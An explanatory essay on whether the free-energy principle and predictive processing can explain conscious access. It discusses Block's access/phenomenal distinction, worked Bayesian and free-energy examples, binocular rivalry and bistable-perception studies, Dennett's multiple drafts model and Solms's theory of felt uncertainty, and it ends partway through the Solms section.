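# Can the free-energy principle and predictive processing explain conscious access?

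## Conscious access, prediction error and free energy: the basic concepts

Conscious access is the availability of information to a person for report, reasoning and deliberate action. The brain processes much information that never becomes available in this way, and researchers have long tried to explain why. Over the past three decades, many have come to think that the brain holds a model of its surroundings, uses it to predict its own sensory input, and corrects itself when the prediction fails. The neuroscientist Karl Friston generalised this idea into the free-energy principle, a mathematical claim about anything that keeps itself in existence. Several theorists now use these ideas to explain conscious access, though they disagree sharply about how.

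The hum of a refrigerator illustrates the problem of conscious access. Someone absorbed in work at home usually does not notice it, and if a visitor asked whether there was any noise in the room, she would probably say no. When the compressor switches off, she notices at once and can even say what the sound was like. Her auditory system must have been processing the hum all along, or its end could have made no difference to her. A theory of conscious access needs to explain what changed when she noticed, and why it changed then.

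Amir, Assaf and colleagues (2023), in *Experiencing without knowing?*, created a laboratory version of this case. Participants listened to a mixture of sounds such as cat meows and sirens, and in two thirds of the trials a faint, steady noise also played. The experimenters turned the other sounds off one by one, asked whether the participant still heard anything, then stopped the noise and asked whether anything had changed. Finally, the participant heard two noises and tried to pick the one that had been playing. Across 103 people, in about 12 percent of the trials with noise, the listener denied hearing anything and then noticed the noise stop. The 40 people with enough of these trials to analyse picked the right noise at odds of about 2.4 to 1, compared with 1 to 1 for guessing. When listeners missed both the noise and its end, they did no better than guessing.

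The evidence for this effect is fairly weak, since the comparison between noticing the end and missing it included twenty people and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). A second experiment helps to rule out one simpler explanation, that the abrupt ending alone is enough to identify the sound. Listeners who heard only a burst of 30 to 50 milliseconds identified the noise less well.

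### Access and experience

In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block (1995) argued that the word "consciousness" covers several different things, and that scientists slide from one to another without noticing. The two that matter most here are phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience: a state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, such as tasting coffee or having a toothache. Block admits that he cannot define this without circularity and can only point to examples. A state is access-conscious if its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block does not treat the control of speech as necessary, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

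The word "poised" matters because a person can have access to something she never mentions. "Rational" matters because of blindsight. Damage to the primary visual cortex leaves some patients with a blind area in their field of view. If an experimenter flashes a line there, the patient reports seeing nothing, yet when pressed to guess whether it was vertical or horizontal, he often guesses correctly. Block does not count this as access, because the information influences the patient's guess but he cannot reason from it or act on it unprompted. Correct guesses in forced-choice experiments are therefore weak evidence of access.

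To show that the two concepts differ, Block imagines a patient who learns to prompt himself. The thought that there is an X in his blind area simply comes to him, as the solution to a problem might, and he reasons from it freely while insisting that he sees nothing there. He would have access to the X without visual experience of it. No such patient seems to exist. Block's example of the reverse case, which resembles the refrigerator, is a person deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been pounding outside for some time. On Block's reading, she experienced the noise all along and gained access to it at noon. Others doubt that she experienced the noise before noon, and Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, propose that phenomenal content and access are two conditions that any conscious state must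 meet, not two types of consciousness.

Mudrik and colleagues use "access" to mean that information encoded by some subsystems of the brain becomes available to other subsystems with their own influence on behaviour. The word can also suggest a little person inside the head who does the accessing, which they reject. Exactly which subsystems are involved remains in dispute.

### Being conscious, and being conscious of something

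A person under deep anaesthesia and the person at her desk both lack access to the refrigerator's hum, but for different reasons. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the global state of consciousness (waking, dreamless sleep, the vegetative state) from its contents, such as the sight of a red rose or the smell of coffee. Doctors assess the global state with tools like the Glasgow Coma Scale, which scores how a patient responds. To study contents, experimenters keep the person awake, hold the stimulus as constant as they can, and look for what differs between the times she perceives it and the times she does not.

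The theories here treat conscious access mainly as a question about contents. The global state still limits those contents, and Whyte and colleagues complain that researchers too often treat it as a mere background condition. Access should also not be equated with being conscious *of* something, nor experience with simply being conscious. As Block points out, seeing a square is an experience of something, whether or not the creature that sees it can reason about squares.

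### How a brain could work by prediction

Predictive accounts begin with a generative model, which Friston and Parr (2026) define in *The phantastic organ* as a joint probability distribution over hidden causes and their observable consequences. The causes are hidden in the sense that the brain has no direct contact with them. When a refrigerator's compressor is running, for example, the brain has access only to the vibrations at the eardrum. The model has two parts. The prior gives the probability of each cause before any evidence arrives, such as the fairly high probability that a compressor is running in a kitchen. The likelihood gives the probability of each observation given a particular cause, such as the probability of a low, steady hum if a compressor is running. In perception, the brain uses the model in reverse to infer the probable cause of the hum. Friston and Parr illustrate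 this with a painting by Giuseppe Arcimboldo from about 1590, which looks like a bowl of vegetables one way up and a face the other. The viewer sees the face because of what their own model contributes.

The model has levels. In the early 1990s David Mumford proposed that a "higher" area of the cortex, which deals in more abstract features, sends a "lower" area a template of the activity it expects there. The lower area compares the template with its actual activity and sends back only what the template failed to capture, which is the prediction error. The higher area revises its estimate to shrink the error and sends down a new template, and this cycle repeats at every level of the hierarchy simultaneously. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) stresses how much this differs from the older view that the brain builds a percept by accumulating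 sensory evidence. In this model, the descending predictions determine what a person perceives, and the ascending errors correct those predictions.

Prediction error may well explain part of the refrigerator example. A steady hum is easy to predict, so it produces little error. When the hum stops, the prediction no longer matches the sound, and the error jumps. But the person at the desk could also have noticed the hum by listening for it, with no change in the sound, so a jump in error cannot be the only route to access.

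Errors also differ in how much they should count. A glimpse of the road in fog is less reliable than a clear view at noon. Precision is the estimated reliability of a signal or belief, formally the inverse of its variance. Friston and Parr compare it to a volume control on the error signal. The higher the precision, the more an error changes the estimate at the level above. Many theorists identify attention with the brain's setting of precision.

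### One update, with numbers

Suppose the brain has to estimate a single quantity, say how far to the left or right a sound is coming from, in arbitrary units. Before the sound arrives its best guess is 0, with precision 1. The ear then supplies an observation of 10, also with precision 1. If both the prior and the noise in the observation follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, Bayes' rule gives the new estimate exactly:

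new estimate = prior guess + [observation precision ÷ (observation precision + prior precision)] × prediction error

The prediction error is 10 − 0 = 10 and the weight on it is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5, so the new estimate is 5. This is the mean of the posterior belief, the probabilities that the brain assigns to possible causes after taking the evidence into account. The precisions add up to 2, so the brain is now more certain than before, even though its new estimate matches neither the prior estimate of 0 nor the value of 10 from the ear.

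The same observation gives a different estimate when the precisions change. If the sound is clear, with precision 4, the weight rises to 0.8 and the estimate moves to 8. If the brain was very sure of its guess, with prior precision 9 against an observation of precision 1, the weight falls to 0.1 and the estimate moves only to 1.

A brain could reach its estimate of the weight gradually, starting from 0, instead of calculating it in one step. At 0, the observation pulls the estimate up with a force of 10 (precision times error) and nothing pulls it back. At 2, the observation pulls up with a force of 8 and the prior pulls down with a force of 2. At 5, the two forces are equal and the estimate stops changing. The remaining error of 5 between the observation and the estimate is called the residual error. Theorists can agree on all these numbers and still disagree about awareness, because some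 tie access to the final estimate and others to the remaining error and uncertainty.

### Variational free energy

In this simple case, the estimate slides towards the value that minimises half the sum of the squared errors, each multiplied by its precision. This quantity is 50 when the estimate is 0, falls to 25 at 5, and rises back to 50 at 10. *Perceptual multistability* (2025) notes that variational free energy reduces to such a sum when all the distributions are Gaussian. The general definition also covers other cases.

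Write *s* for the hidden causes, *o* for the observation, *p* for the probabilities in the generative model and *q*(*s*) for the belief that the brain currently holds about the causes. The free energy *F* then breaks down in two ways:

*F* = divergence between *q*(*s*) and *p*(*s* | *o*) + surprisal, −ln *p*(*o*)

*F* = divergence between *q*(*s*) and *p*(*s*) − accuracy, the average of ln *p*(*o* | *s*) under *q*(*s*)

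In the top line, the divergence measures how far the brain's belief lies from the exact answer that Bayes' rule would give. It is zero if they match and positive otherwise. Surprisal measures how improbable the observation is under the model as a whole. Because the divergence is never negative, free energy is never lower than surprisal, which makes it an upper bound. The bound is useful because the brain usually cannot calculate surprisal itself, which would require adding up the probability of the observation under every possible cause. Whyte and colleagues call surprisal "surprise", as much of the literature does, but a person might not feel surprised by a very improbable pattern of input.

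The bottom line contains only quantities the brain could calculate. Its divergence term, complexity, measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. Accuracy measures how well the belief accounts for the observation. Free energy is therefore low when the belief explains the input without moving further from the prior than necessary. Whyte and colleagues explain that penalizing complexity is useful because sensory input is noisy, and a brain that refitted its beliefs to every fluctuation would fit the noise and predict the next input badly.

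Both breakdowns apply to the worked example. The table compares three beliefs the brain might hold after observing 10, depending on whether it ignores the observation, combines it correctly with the prior, or accepts it without using the prior. The values are calculated with natural logarithms.

| Belief after the observation | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy | Divergence from the exact answer | Surprisal |
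|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the prior (mean 0, variance 1) | 0 | −51.42 | 51.42 | 25.15 | 26.27 |
| Exact posterior (mean 5, variance 0.5) | 12.60 | −13.67 | 26.27 | 0 | 26.27 |
| Accept the observation (mean 10, variance 1) | 50.00 | −1.42 | 51.42 | 25.15 | 26.27 |

Free energy is lowest for the correct combination, where it equals the surprisal. The surprisal is the same in every row, so changing beliefs about the sound cannot reduce it. To reduce it, the brain would need a better model or a different observation. It can get a different observation by acting, for instance by turning the head. Theorists use a related score, expected free energy, to compare actions whose results are not yet known.

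### The free-energy principle, predictive processing and active inference

Writers often use these names as if they meant the same thing, and the confusion does real damage in debates about consciousness.

The free-energy principle is the most general of them and is not specific to brains. It holds that any system that keeps itself in existence, by staying within a limited range of typical states, will look as if it were minimising variational free energy. Rorot (2021), in *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, calls this a simple tautology about living systems. Friston, in *The Physics of 'As If'*, compares the principle to treating the moon as a plain sphere, which works for describing its orbit but not for choosing a landing site. Physicists could not measure this free energy in brain tissue. Its mathematics comes from the physics of heat, but Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*,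 traces how free energy became a purely statistical quantity as the mathematics passed through machine learning. Andrews concludes that the principle is a modelling framework, and that critics who demand that it be falsifiable misunderstand what kind of thing it is. If so, the principle alone cannot explain why someone notices a refrigerator, since it applies to her equally well before and after she does.

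Predictive processing is an empirical claim about brains, so it could be false. It implies that neurons carry predictions down the cortical hierarchy and errors up it, and that something in the brain adjusts the precision of the errors. Friston's list of what must be added to the free-energy principle to derive predictive coding, the best-known version of predictive processing, includes three mathematical approximations. Buckley and colleagues call predictive coding one plausible mechanism by which an organism could do what the principle describes. Evidence against this mechanism in the cortex would not refute the principle, and the principle's generality lends the mechanism little support.

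In active inference, an organism can revise its predictions to fit the input or act to change the input to fit its predictions. According to Friston and Parr, the brain moves a limb by predicting the sensations that would come from the limb in a new position, and reflexes cancel the error by moving it there. In practice, "active inference" now refers to a method of building models. A researcher writes down a generative model for a task and lets a simulated agent choose the policy that should keep free energy lowest. A policy is a sequence of actions, including mental ones such as a shift of attention. The researcher then compares the agent's behaviour with that of people. Whyte and colleagues concede that the framework's novelty lies in its generality, since many narrower models make equivalent predictions.

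None of the three is a theory of consciousness as it stands. Jakob Hohwy and Anil Seth count this as an advantage in *Predictive processing as a systematic basis for identifying the neural correlates* (2020), because a framework that begins without a view about consciousness can help organise the search for the neural basis of consciousness. But a theorist who wants to explain access has to add a claim about which part of the mechanism matters.

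### Making a stimulus invisible, and two brain responses

Tests of such claims need a stimulus that reaches the brain without reaching awareness. In masking, the experimenter shows a picture or word for a few hundredths of a second and follows it immediately with a jumble of shapes. Viewers often report seeing only the jumble, though they would easily have seen the picture or word without it. Continuous flash suppression can keep a still picture out of awareness for seconds at a time by showing it to one eye while the other eye sees bright patterns that change several times a second. Neither technique quite reproduces the refrigerator example, in which the hum is audible but gets no attention.

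*New methods, old questions* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes two standards for deciding whether a participant was unaware of a stimulus. Under the subjective standard, people are unaware of a stimulus if they say they did not perceive it. Under the objective standard, they are unaware only if they cannot tell it from an alternative better than chance. Suppose a participant reports seeing nothing but gets 60 percent right on a two-way choice. If that score is reliable, it is a sign of unconscious perception by the subjective standard and of awareness by the objective one. Even the objective standard, which seems stricter, can misclassify participants. Researchers who analyse only the participants who scored at chance will include some who saw the stimulus now and then but were unlucky on the awareness test.

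Many experiments also record electrical activity from the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and average it over many trials to show the brain's response to a stimulus millisecond by millisecond. Two responses come up often in this field. When a run of identical tones ends in a different one, the voltage over the front and middle of the scalp becomes more negative, usually between 100 and 250 milliseconds after the change. This response, the mismatch negativity, appears even when people are reading or watching a silent film, and many predictive theorists take it to be a prediction error. The P3b is a later, positive wave that starts at about 300 milliseconds and is widespread but strongest towards the back of the head. It is often large when people detect and report a stimulus, so some researchers have treated it as a signature of conscious access.

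Participants normally report what they see, so the P3b might reflect the task of reporting rather than conscious perception. Some experimenters therefore use no-report designs, which infer what people perceive without asking them at the time, and others vary separately whether people perceive a stimulus and whether it matters for their task. *Isolating Neural Signatures of Conscious Speech Perception* (2024) takes the second approach with sine-wave speech, recordings reduced to a few whistling tones that can sound like noise or speech. Listeners' EEG showed an additional negative wave, stronger on the left, when they heard the tones as speech but not when they heard physically identical tones as noise.

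## The view that we become aware of the brain's best guess

Listeners can hear the same sine-wave speech first as noise and then as words. On the best-guess view, this happens because their brains settle on a different hypothesis about what is causing the input, and people become aware of whatever the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability represents. In the worked example about locating a sound, a listener would hear it at 5, where the estimate settles. The residual error might change what she heard next, but she would not hear the error itself.

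The philosopher Jakob Hohwy has developed this view in the most detail, and the philosopher Andy Clark and the neuroscientist Anil Seth hold similar views. Seth describes perception as a "controlled hallucination" because the brain generates the content and sensory signals keep it tied to the world. Clark has suggested calling hallucination "uncontrolled perception" instead, since ordinary perception does put people in touch with their surroundings. All three agree that people see things such as faces and houses, never the error signals that make the brain revise its hypothesis.

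Predictions run between every pair of levels in the hierarchy, so the best guess about a face includes its edges, colours and shading as well as the fact that it is a face.

### Why people see one image at a time

If an experimenter shows a house to one eye and a face to the other, the viewer usually sees the house for a few seconds, then the face, then the house again, for as long as the images stay up, rather than a blend or both at once. This is called binocular rivalry, and it is useful to researchers because the input stays constant while the content of awareness changes. In *Predictive coding explains binocular rivalry*, Hohwy, Roepstorff and Friston (2008) asked why a brain that infers the causes of its input would alternate between the two images.

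Three hypotheses might explain the signals from the two eyes: a face, a house, or a face and a house in the same place. The combined hypothesis predicts both signals, so it has the highest likelihood. But its prior is tiny, because two objects do not normally occupy the same place at the same time. Hohwy and colleagues call this expectation a hyperprior, a very general belief that constrains more specific ones. They think primates learn it because both of their eyes point at the same part of the scene. A reptile whose eyes point in different directions could perhaps see a face and a house together, in different places.

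Some invented numbers show how prior and likelihood trade off:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the two signals | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.550 | 0.01 | 0.00550 | 0.52 |
| House | 0.449 | 0.01 | 0.00449 | 0.43 |
| Face and house in one place | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.00050 | 0.05 |

The combined hypothesis predicts the input fifty times better than either of the others but still has the lowest posterior. The face has a higher posterior than the house only because its prior is a little higher. If the priors were 0.1 for the combined hypothesis, 0.5 for the face and 0.4 for the house, the combined hypothesis would have a posterior of about 0.85 and the viewer would see the two images fused. Viewers do tend to fuse compatible images, and the account implies that a mouthless face shown to one eye and a mouth shown to the other should look like one complete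 face.

### Why the image changes

Once the face hypothesis becomes the viewer's best guess, it predicts the signal from one eye and cancels most of it. Nothing predicts the signal from the other eye, which goes up the hierarchy as a large prediction error. The best guess therefore leaves about half of the input unexplained, and Hohwy and colleagues argue that this makes the guess unstable.

They picture the possible states of the brain as a landscape in which height stands for free energy, and the brain rests in either a face valley or a house valley. It can leave a valley because the valley gets shallower. Brains have learned that the world changes, so the prior for any hypothesis falls the longer the brain holds it, and as the prior falls, the hypothesis cancels less error. Neurons that respond less and less to constant stimulation could bring this about. The brain can also leave by chance,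 when random fluctuations in neural activity carry it over the ridge. Once it moves from the face valley to the house valley, the house hypothesis cancels the house signal, the face signal becomes the unexplained error, and the process begins again.

Older explanations of rivalry also relied on inhibition, adaptation and noise, but they tended to assume that the brain inhibits the signal from the eye whose image the viewer does not see. Hohwy and colleagues instead propose that the high-level hypotheses inhibit each other, so the signal from the suppressed eye stays strong but nothing predicts it. They argue, with good reason, that weakening the signal would make the current percept more stable, and so make it harder to explain why perception alternates.

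### How well the account fits rivalry

The error account makes sense of an odd finding from the 1960s that raising the contrast of the image in one eye mainly shortens the periods in which the viewer sees the other image. On this account, a stronger suppressed signal leaves more error unexplained, which destabilises the current percept sooner. When the stronger image is in view, the brain is already predicting it, so the extra contrast adds little error. The pattern reverses when the other image has very low contrast. Hohwy and colleagues suggest that the low-contrast image's valley is then already so shallow that the brain leaves it easily.

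When experimenters cut up the pictures so that each eye receives half of the face and half of the house, viewers may still see a whole face alternating with a whole house. This is hard to explain as simple competition between the eyes, because neither eye received a whole face or a whole house. A whole face is a much more probable object than one that is half face and half house, so its higher prior can explain the regrouping.

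The account fits a 2007 experiment by Tomas Knapen and colleagues less well. Viewers looked at two blurred gratings at right angles, which can also alternate in awareness. Depth cues made one grating appear to lie behind the other. Since both gratings could then be present at once, the hyperprior against two things in one place should no longer apply and the alternation should weaken, but it did not. Hohwy and colleagues reply that the gratings were so simple and noisy that low levels of the hierarchy handled them without using depth. That may be true, but the same reply could excuse most failures with simple stimuli. Hohwy's group does offer a testable prediction, that depth cues should reduce the alternation in a richer picture, such as the familiar one that looks like either a vase or two faces.

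*Can hierarchical predictive coding explain binocular rivalry?* (2021) argues that the account also cannot explain how reward affects rivalry. The problem may be that paying someone for seeing the face gives her brain no evidence that a face is there, so it should alter neither the prior nor the likelihood.

Two competing models from 2007, one by Noest and colleagues and one by Wilson, also reproduce the alternation and the contrast effects, with little more than inhibition, adaptation and noise. The timing of people's reports therefore gives little reason to believe that the brain uses hypotheses and prediction errors in particular. Evidence for those has to come from measurements of the brain.

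### Estimating errors from reported switches

Weilnhammer, Stuke and colleagues (2017), in *A predictive coding account of bistable perception*, looked for prediction errors with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. Unlike in binocular rivalry, both eyes saw the same moving curve, which looks like a solid object whose rotation seems to switch between clockwise and counter-clockwise. Bistable perception is the general name for this alternation between two interpretations of a constant input.

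Twenty people in the scanner pressed a button whenever the rotation seemed to change direction, which happened every 9.3 seconds on average. In "replay" blocks, a slight difference between the images in the two eyes indicated the direction, and the experimenters reversed it in the same pattern that the participant had just reported for the ambiguous figure. This gave people a similar sequence of percepts from a much less ambiguous stimulus.

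The researchers then built a model that turns each person's button presses into a running estimate of prediction error. After each switch, the model starts with a fairly strong prior that the rotation will continue in the same direction. It combines this prior with the input, which supports both directions equally. If the resulting probability is 0.8 for the direction the person is seeing, the error is the remaining 0.2, which is the evidence for the other direction. This error makes the prior less precise, which leaves more probability on the other direction and makes the next error larger. A switch is most likely when the two directions are equally probable, at 0.5 each. After the switch, the prior returns to full strength and the error drops.

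The model by Weilnhammer and colleagues, in which the error grows until the percept flips, is simpler than the 2008 account by Hohwy and colleagues. In the 2008 account, a large unexplained signal is present throughout, and the current hypothesis gradually weakens.

The model matched behaviour well. Simulated percepts lasted 10.4 seconds on average, with the usual spread of many short and a few long ones. People whose estimated starting prior was more precise switched less often (a correlation of −0.88), but this is mostly a check that the model was working, since the researchers estimated the prior from the switches. In a better test, they estimated the prior from the first two runs and compared it with switching in the third, and the correlation was still −0.76. Average error was 0.36 for the ambiguous figure and 0.26 for the replay.

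In the scanner data, activity in the left and right inferior frontal gyrus (on the lower side of the frontal lobe) and insula (a nearby fold of cortex) rose and fell with the estimated error. The effects were strong (*t* values from 6.7 to 7.9, after correction for testing the whole brain). Two simpler analyses found nothing at this threshold. One compared switches in the ambiguous blocks with switches in the replay, and the other looked for any difference due to ambiguity itself. Averaged across people, activity in these frontal regions climbed gradually towards each switch.

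The match is impressive, but it may partly reflect how the researchers obtained the errors. By design, the model's error rises from one reported switch to the next, so it would correlate with any brain signal that builds up between button presses, including a growing readiness to press the button. The two simpler analyses contain no such gradual rise, so the model's advantage over them does not rule out this explanation. Weilnhammer and colleagues say that the imaging results apply only to their stimulus, which, unlike binocular rivalry, nearly always switches when the figure's front and back overlap. Their model also explained the behaviour better than three older ones, but they do not claim that it is better in general, because the older models were mostly built for rivalry.

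### Does the frontal cortex cause the switches?

Some researchers think that frontal activity during bistable perception follows each switch and reflects noticing and reporting it. Experimenters can test this by disrupting the region. If the activity is only a consequence of switching, disrupting it should not change how often perception switches.

Weilnhammer, Fritsch and colleagues (2021), in *An active role of inferior frontal cortex in conscious experience*, proposed that an area of visual cortex specialised for motion detects conflict between the current percept and the input and signals it to the inferior frontal cortex, and that feedback from there resolves the conflict. When they used magnetic pulses to dampen the frontal region, people switched between interpretations less often. *Ischemic lesions to the inferior frontal cortex slow perceptual switching* (2026) found a similar effect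 in stroke patients. Those with damage to the right inferior frontal cortex held on to each interpretation for longer than those whose damage was close by but spared it.

Both results fit the idea that the region helps turn error into a change of percept. They fit less well with the idea that it only registers changes, although patients who failed to notice or report some switches would also appear to have longer percepts.

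Earlier work on the parietal cortex, further back in the brain, suggested that one part carries errors and a neighbouring part carries predictions. If so, dampening the first should slow switching and dampening the second should speed it up. Schauer and colleagues (2024), in *Parietal theta burst TMS does not modulate bistable perception*, tested this in three experiments with three different displays and found no effect, even when they pooled the data. Weilnhammer (2024), in *Where is the ghost in the shell?*, accepts that this contradicts the predicted split.

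He still argues that some neurons carry predictions, which keep experience steady against random fluctuations, while others carry errors, which keep it sensitive to change. The frontal results give this some support, because damage and magnetic pulses changed how long each percept lasted, but people still saw one interpretation or the other. If people experienced the errors, one might expect interfering with the error circuit to change what they saw in stranger ways.

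### Winning without awareness

Rivalry can show at most why a person sees a face rather than a house. As Hohwy and Seth point out, following the philosopher John Searle, the participant was already conscious before she entered the scanner. A theory of conscious access also has to explain why some contents never reach awareness. The best-guess view suggests an obvious criterion, that a content reaches awareness by becoming the brain's best guess.

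Dołęga and Dewhurst (2020), in *Fame in the predictive brain*, argue that this criterion fails. The winning hypothesis is supposed to have the highest posterior probability and so determine what the system does. But some states guide behaviour although the person seems to be unaware of them, as with the correct guesses of blindsight patients. In subliminal priming, a stimulus that a mask keeps the viewer from noticing changes how quickly or accurately she responds to the next one. If a hypothesis counts as winning when it guides behaviour, these states have won, so winning cannot be what makes a content conscious.

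A defender of the best-guess view has a decent answer for blindsight. Suppose the patient's brain gives a probability of 0.6 to there being nothing in the blind area, 0.3 to a vertical line and 0.1 to a horizontal one. The best guess is "nothing", so the view correctly predicts that he will report seeing nothing. If the experimenter makes him choose between the two lines, he will pick the vertical one and be right about three times in four. On this reading, he can do this because a hypothesis that isn't the best guess still carries useful information.

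This answer is less convincing the more accurate the patient's guesses are. A signal that reliably distinguishes vertical from horizontal lines is also good evidence that a line is there, so a patient who was almost always right would need an extremely strong prior that nothing is there. Also, if losing hypotheses can steer behaviour too, then a hypothesis need not have the highest posterior to control a person's actions, and the view needs some other account of how awareness is connected with control.

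The defence does not work for the refrigerator. The listener's brain must have been predicting the hum well, or the error would not have jumped when the hum stopped. By the standard of explaining the input, the hum hypothesis had been winning all along, yet she had no access to the hum. A defender could add that the hum signal had low precision because she was attending to something else, but that would explain her lack of access by precision rather than by which hypothesis was winning.

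Rivalry is an awkward case for this view. Neuroscience News' *Human Early Visual Cortex Subconsciously Resolves Invisible Conflicts* (2016) describes experiments by Jinyou Zou, Sheng He and Peng Zhang, who found that patterns shown to the two eyes can compete even when the viewer cannot see them. The researchers think that this competition takes place in sensory cortex with little help from frontal and parietal regions. If so, the brain can resolve a conflict between two images without either reaching awareness, and the frontal loop is not necessary for all such competition. Best-guess theorists can say that this contest was local and that the viewer was aware of some other hypothesis that won overall, but they then need to explain which contests determine awareness. The finding is also hard to reconcile with earlier work by the same group, which suggested that the brain needs focused attention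 to resolve such conflicts. Some theorists even explain rivalry itself by shifts of attention.

Hohwy has never claimed that minimising prediction error is enough for consciousness. In his 2014 blog post *Consciousness in the predictive mind*, he writes that he does not believe very simple creatures are conscious, though they too may minimise prediction error. He prefers the modest project of assuming that someone is conscious and asking why her experience has the content and structure it does. When a commenter pointed out that the brain represents far more than anyone is conscious of, Hohwy replied that the selection among these representations probably has to do with action, and through action with the unity of consciousness. So to explain access, even the main advocate of the best-guess view adds a condition beyond being the best guess.

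### Borrowing from the multiple drafts model

Dołęga and Dewhurst add a different condition, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In his multiple drafts model, the brain produces many partial interpretations, or drafts, at once in different places and keeps revising them. Dennett denies that there is a particular place or moment in the brain at which a draft becomes conscious. Some drafts come to influence memory, speech and later action, and others fade without much effect. For Dennett, being conscious consists in having this kind of influence. He later compared it to fame, which consists in being talked about, and Dołęga and Dewhurst take their title from this comparison.

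This handles the troublesome cases well. The line in the blind area influences one forced guess and little else. A hidden prime speeds up a single response. The hum has almost no influence until it stops, and then the listener can remember it, describe it and check whether the refrigerator is broken. In each case, access depends on how far the content's influence spreads, and the posterior probability matters only so far as it affects that spread.

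Dołęga and Dewhurst justify the combination by pointing out that attention and internal competition play similar roles in both frameworks. That is a reason to think the frameworks are compatible, but the repair is not an achievement of predictive processing, because the criterion for consciousness comes entirely from Dennett. If neuroscientists discovered that the cortex sends no prediction errors up its hierarchy, the multiple drafts model would be unaffected, because the drafts could compete in some other way. Without Dennett's criterion, however, predictive processing had no way to distinguish the blindsight patient's guess from an ordinary perception.

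Predictive processing could still contribute by explaining *which* drafts spread. Perhaps a content gains influence when its errors have high precision, or when it bears on what the person is about to do. Without some such addition, the repair comes close to restating the definition of conscious access, which is that a content widely influences memory, speech and action. The repair alone would not explain why the refrigerator's hum became influential at the moment it stopped. The obvious candidate explanation is the burst of error that the silence caused, but on the best-guess view that error only pushes the brain from one hypothesis to another.

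## The view that consciousness is unresolved error and felt uncertainty

The neuropsychologist and psychoanalyst Mark Solms gives that burst of error a much larger role. In his theory, successful predictions operate unconsciously, and a person is conscious of whatever her predictions have failed to handle. She does not hear the refrigerator while it runs, because she doesn't need to respond to it. When it stops, she is briefly unsure what has happened or whether she needs to act, and this uncertainty makes the change conscious.

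*How and Why Consciousness Arises* (Solms and Friston, 2018) sets out the mathematics of the theory, and *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (Solms, 2019) explains it for psychologists. Researchers looking for the neural basis of consciousness have mostly used vision as their model, but Solms and Friston begin with hunger, thirst and pain, and treat seeing and thinking as extensions of feeling. They also offer the theory as an answer to why any physical process comes with experience, which is a different question from why a person gains access to one thing and not another.

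### Why feeling comes first

Perception, learning and memory often happen without awareness, so Solms thinks that explaining how they work cannot show why they are sometimes conscious. Feeling seems different to him, because there are no known cases of a feeling that isn't felt. He concludes that theorists should ask what feeling does for an animal.

This argument depends on the meaning of "feeling." The word implies that someone feels something, but the brain process behind hunger might still run without any experience of hunger. Solms accepts that the body regulates blood pressure without the person feeling anything, so the theory depends on his account of what feeling adds.

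An animal can survive only if its body stays within narrow limits. A human's core temperature has to stay at about 36.5 to 37.5 °C. In Friston's terms, the organism's model predicts that it will be in this range, so any departure from it is a prediction error. Reflexes such as sweating correct the error up to a point. When sweating can't cool a person enough, she has to do something, such as move into the shade, and Solms holds that feeling arises at this point. Moving away from the expected range feels unpleasant and moving back feels pleasant. Within the range, she feels nothing about her temperature.

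A thermostat also corrects departures from a set point, and Solms does not think that thermostats are conscious. Unlike a thermostat, an animal has several needs, and it cannot trade them against each other at a fixed rate. Hunger may outweigh tiredness only up to a point, or only in some circumstances. The animal cannot eat and sleep at the same time, so it has to keep its needs distinct and rank them again as circumstances change. Solms suggests that needs feel different from one another because this keeps them distinct, and that an animal cannot feel all of them at once, so the context determines which one it feels.

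Fixed rules might still be enough for an animal whose world never surprised it, but they fail when the animal cannot predict what its choices will lead to. An antelope that finds its usual waterhole dry has to try something and keep track of how well it is going. If it follows a valley and the ground gets damper, finding water becomes more likely, and on Solms's account the antelope starts to feel better before it has drunk anything. If the ground gets drier, it feels worse and may turn back. Feeling thus lets the animal choose by expected results instead of waiting for actual ones. Solms calls consciousness "felt uncertainty" for this reason.

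He uses "uncertainty" in an unusual sense. Someone can dread going hungry tomorrow even though she is certain, in the ordinary sense, that it will happen. The theory can allow for this because her model has a built-in prediction that she will be fed, so hunger is improbable under that model however sure she is that it is coming.

### The equations

Solms and Friston simplify the general formula for free energy until it contains only a prediction error, *e*, and its precision, *ω*:

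*F* = ½(*e*·*ω*·*e* − log *ω*)

The term *e*·*ω*·*e* is the squared error multiplied by its precision, as in the example of locating a sound. The other term, −log *ω*, grows as precision falls. Without this term, the brain could ignore any error by setting its precision to zero.

Besides acting and revising its beliefs, the brain can lower *F* by adjusting the precision, which changes at this rate:

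d*ω*/d*t* = ½(1/*ω* − *e*·*e*)

Precision rises when 1/*ω* is larger than the squared error, falls when it is smaller, and stops changing when the two are equal. If precision starts at 1 and the error stays at 2, *F* starts at 2 and precision falls, at first at a rate of 1.5. Precision settles at 0.25, the inverse of the squared error, where *F* is about 1.19. If the error stays at 0.5 instead, precision rises from 1 to 4, and *F* drops from 0.125 to about −0.19. The negative value has no special meaning, because the formula leaves out a constant of about 0.92.

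| Once precision has settled | Error of 2 | Error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, *ω* | 0.25 | 4 |
| Free energy, *F* | 1.19 | −0.19 |
| Influence on beliefs and actions, *ω* × *e* | 0.5 | 2 |
| Expected free energy, −½ log *ω* | 0.69 | −0.69 |

The bottom row gives Solms and Friston's approximation of the organism's expected free energy, which they equate with its uncertainty. If the antelope's error shrinks from 2 to 0.5, its expected free energy falls from 0.69 to −0.69, and this fall is what feels good.

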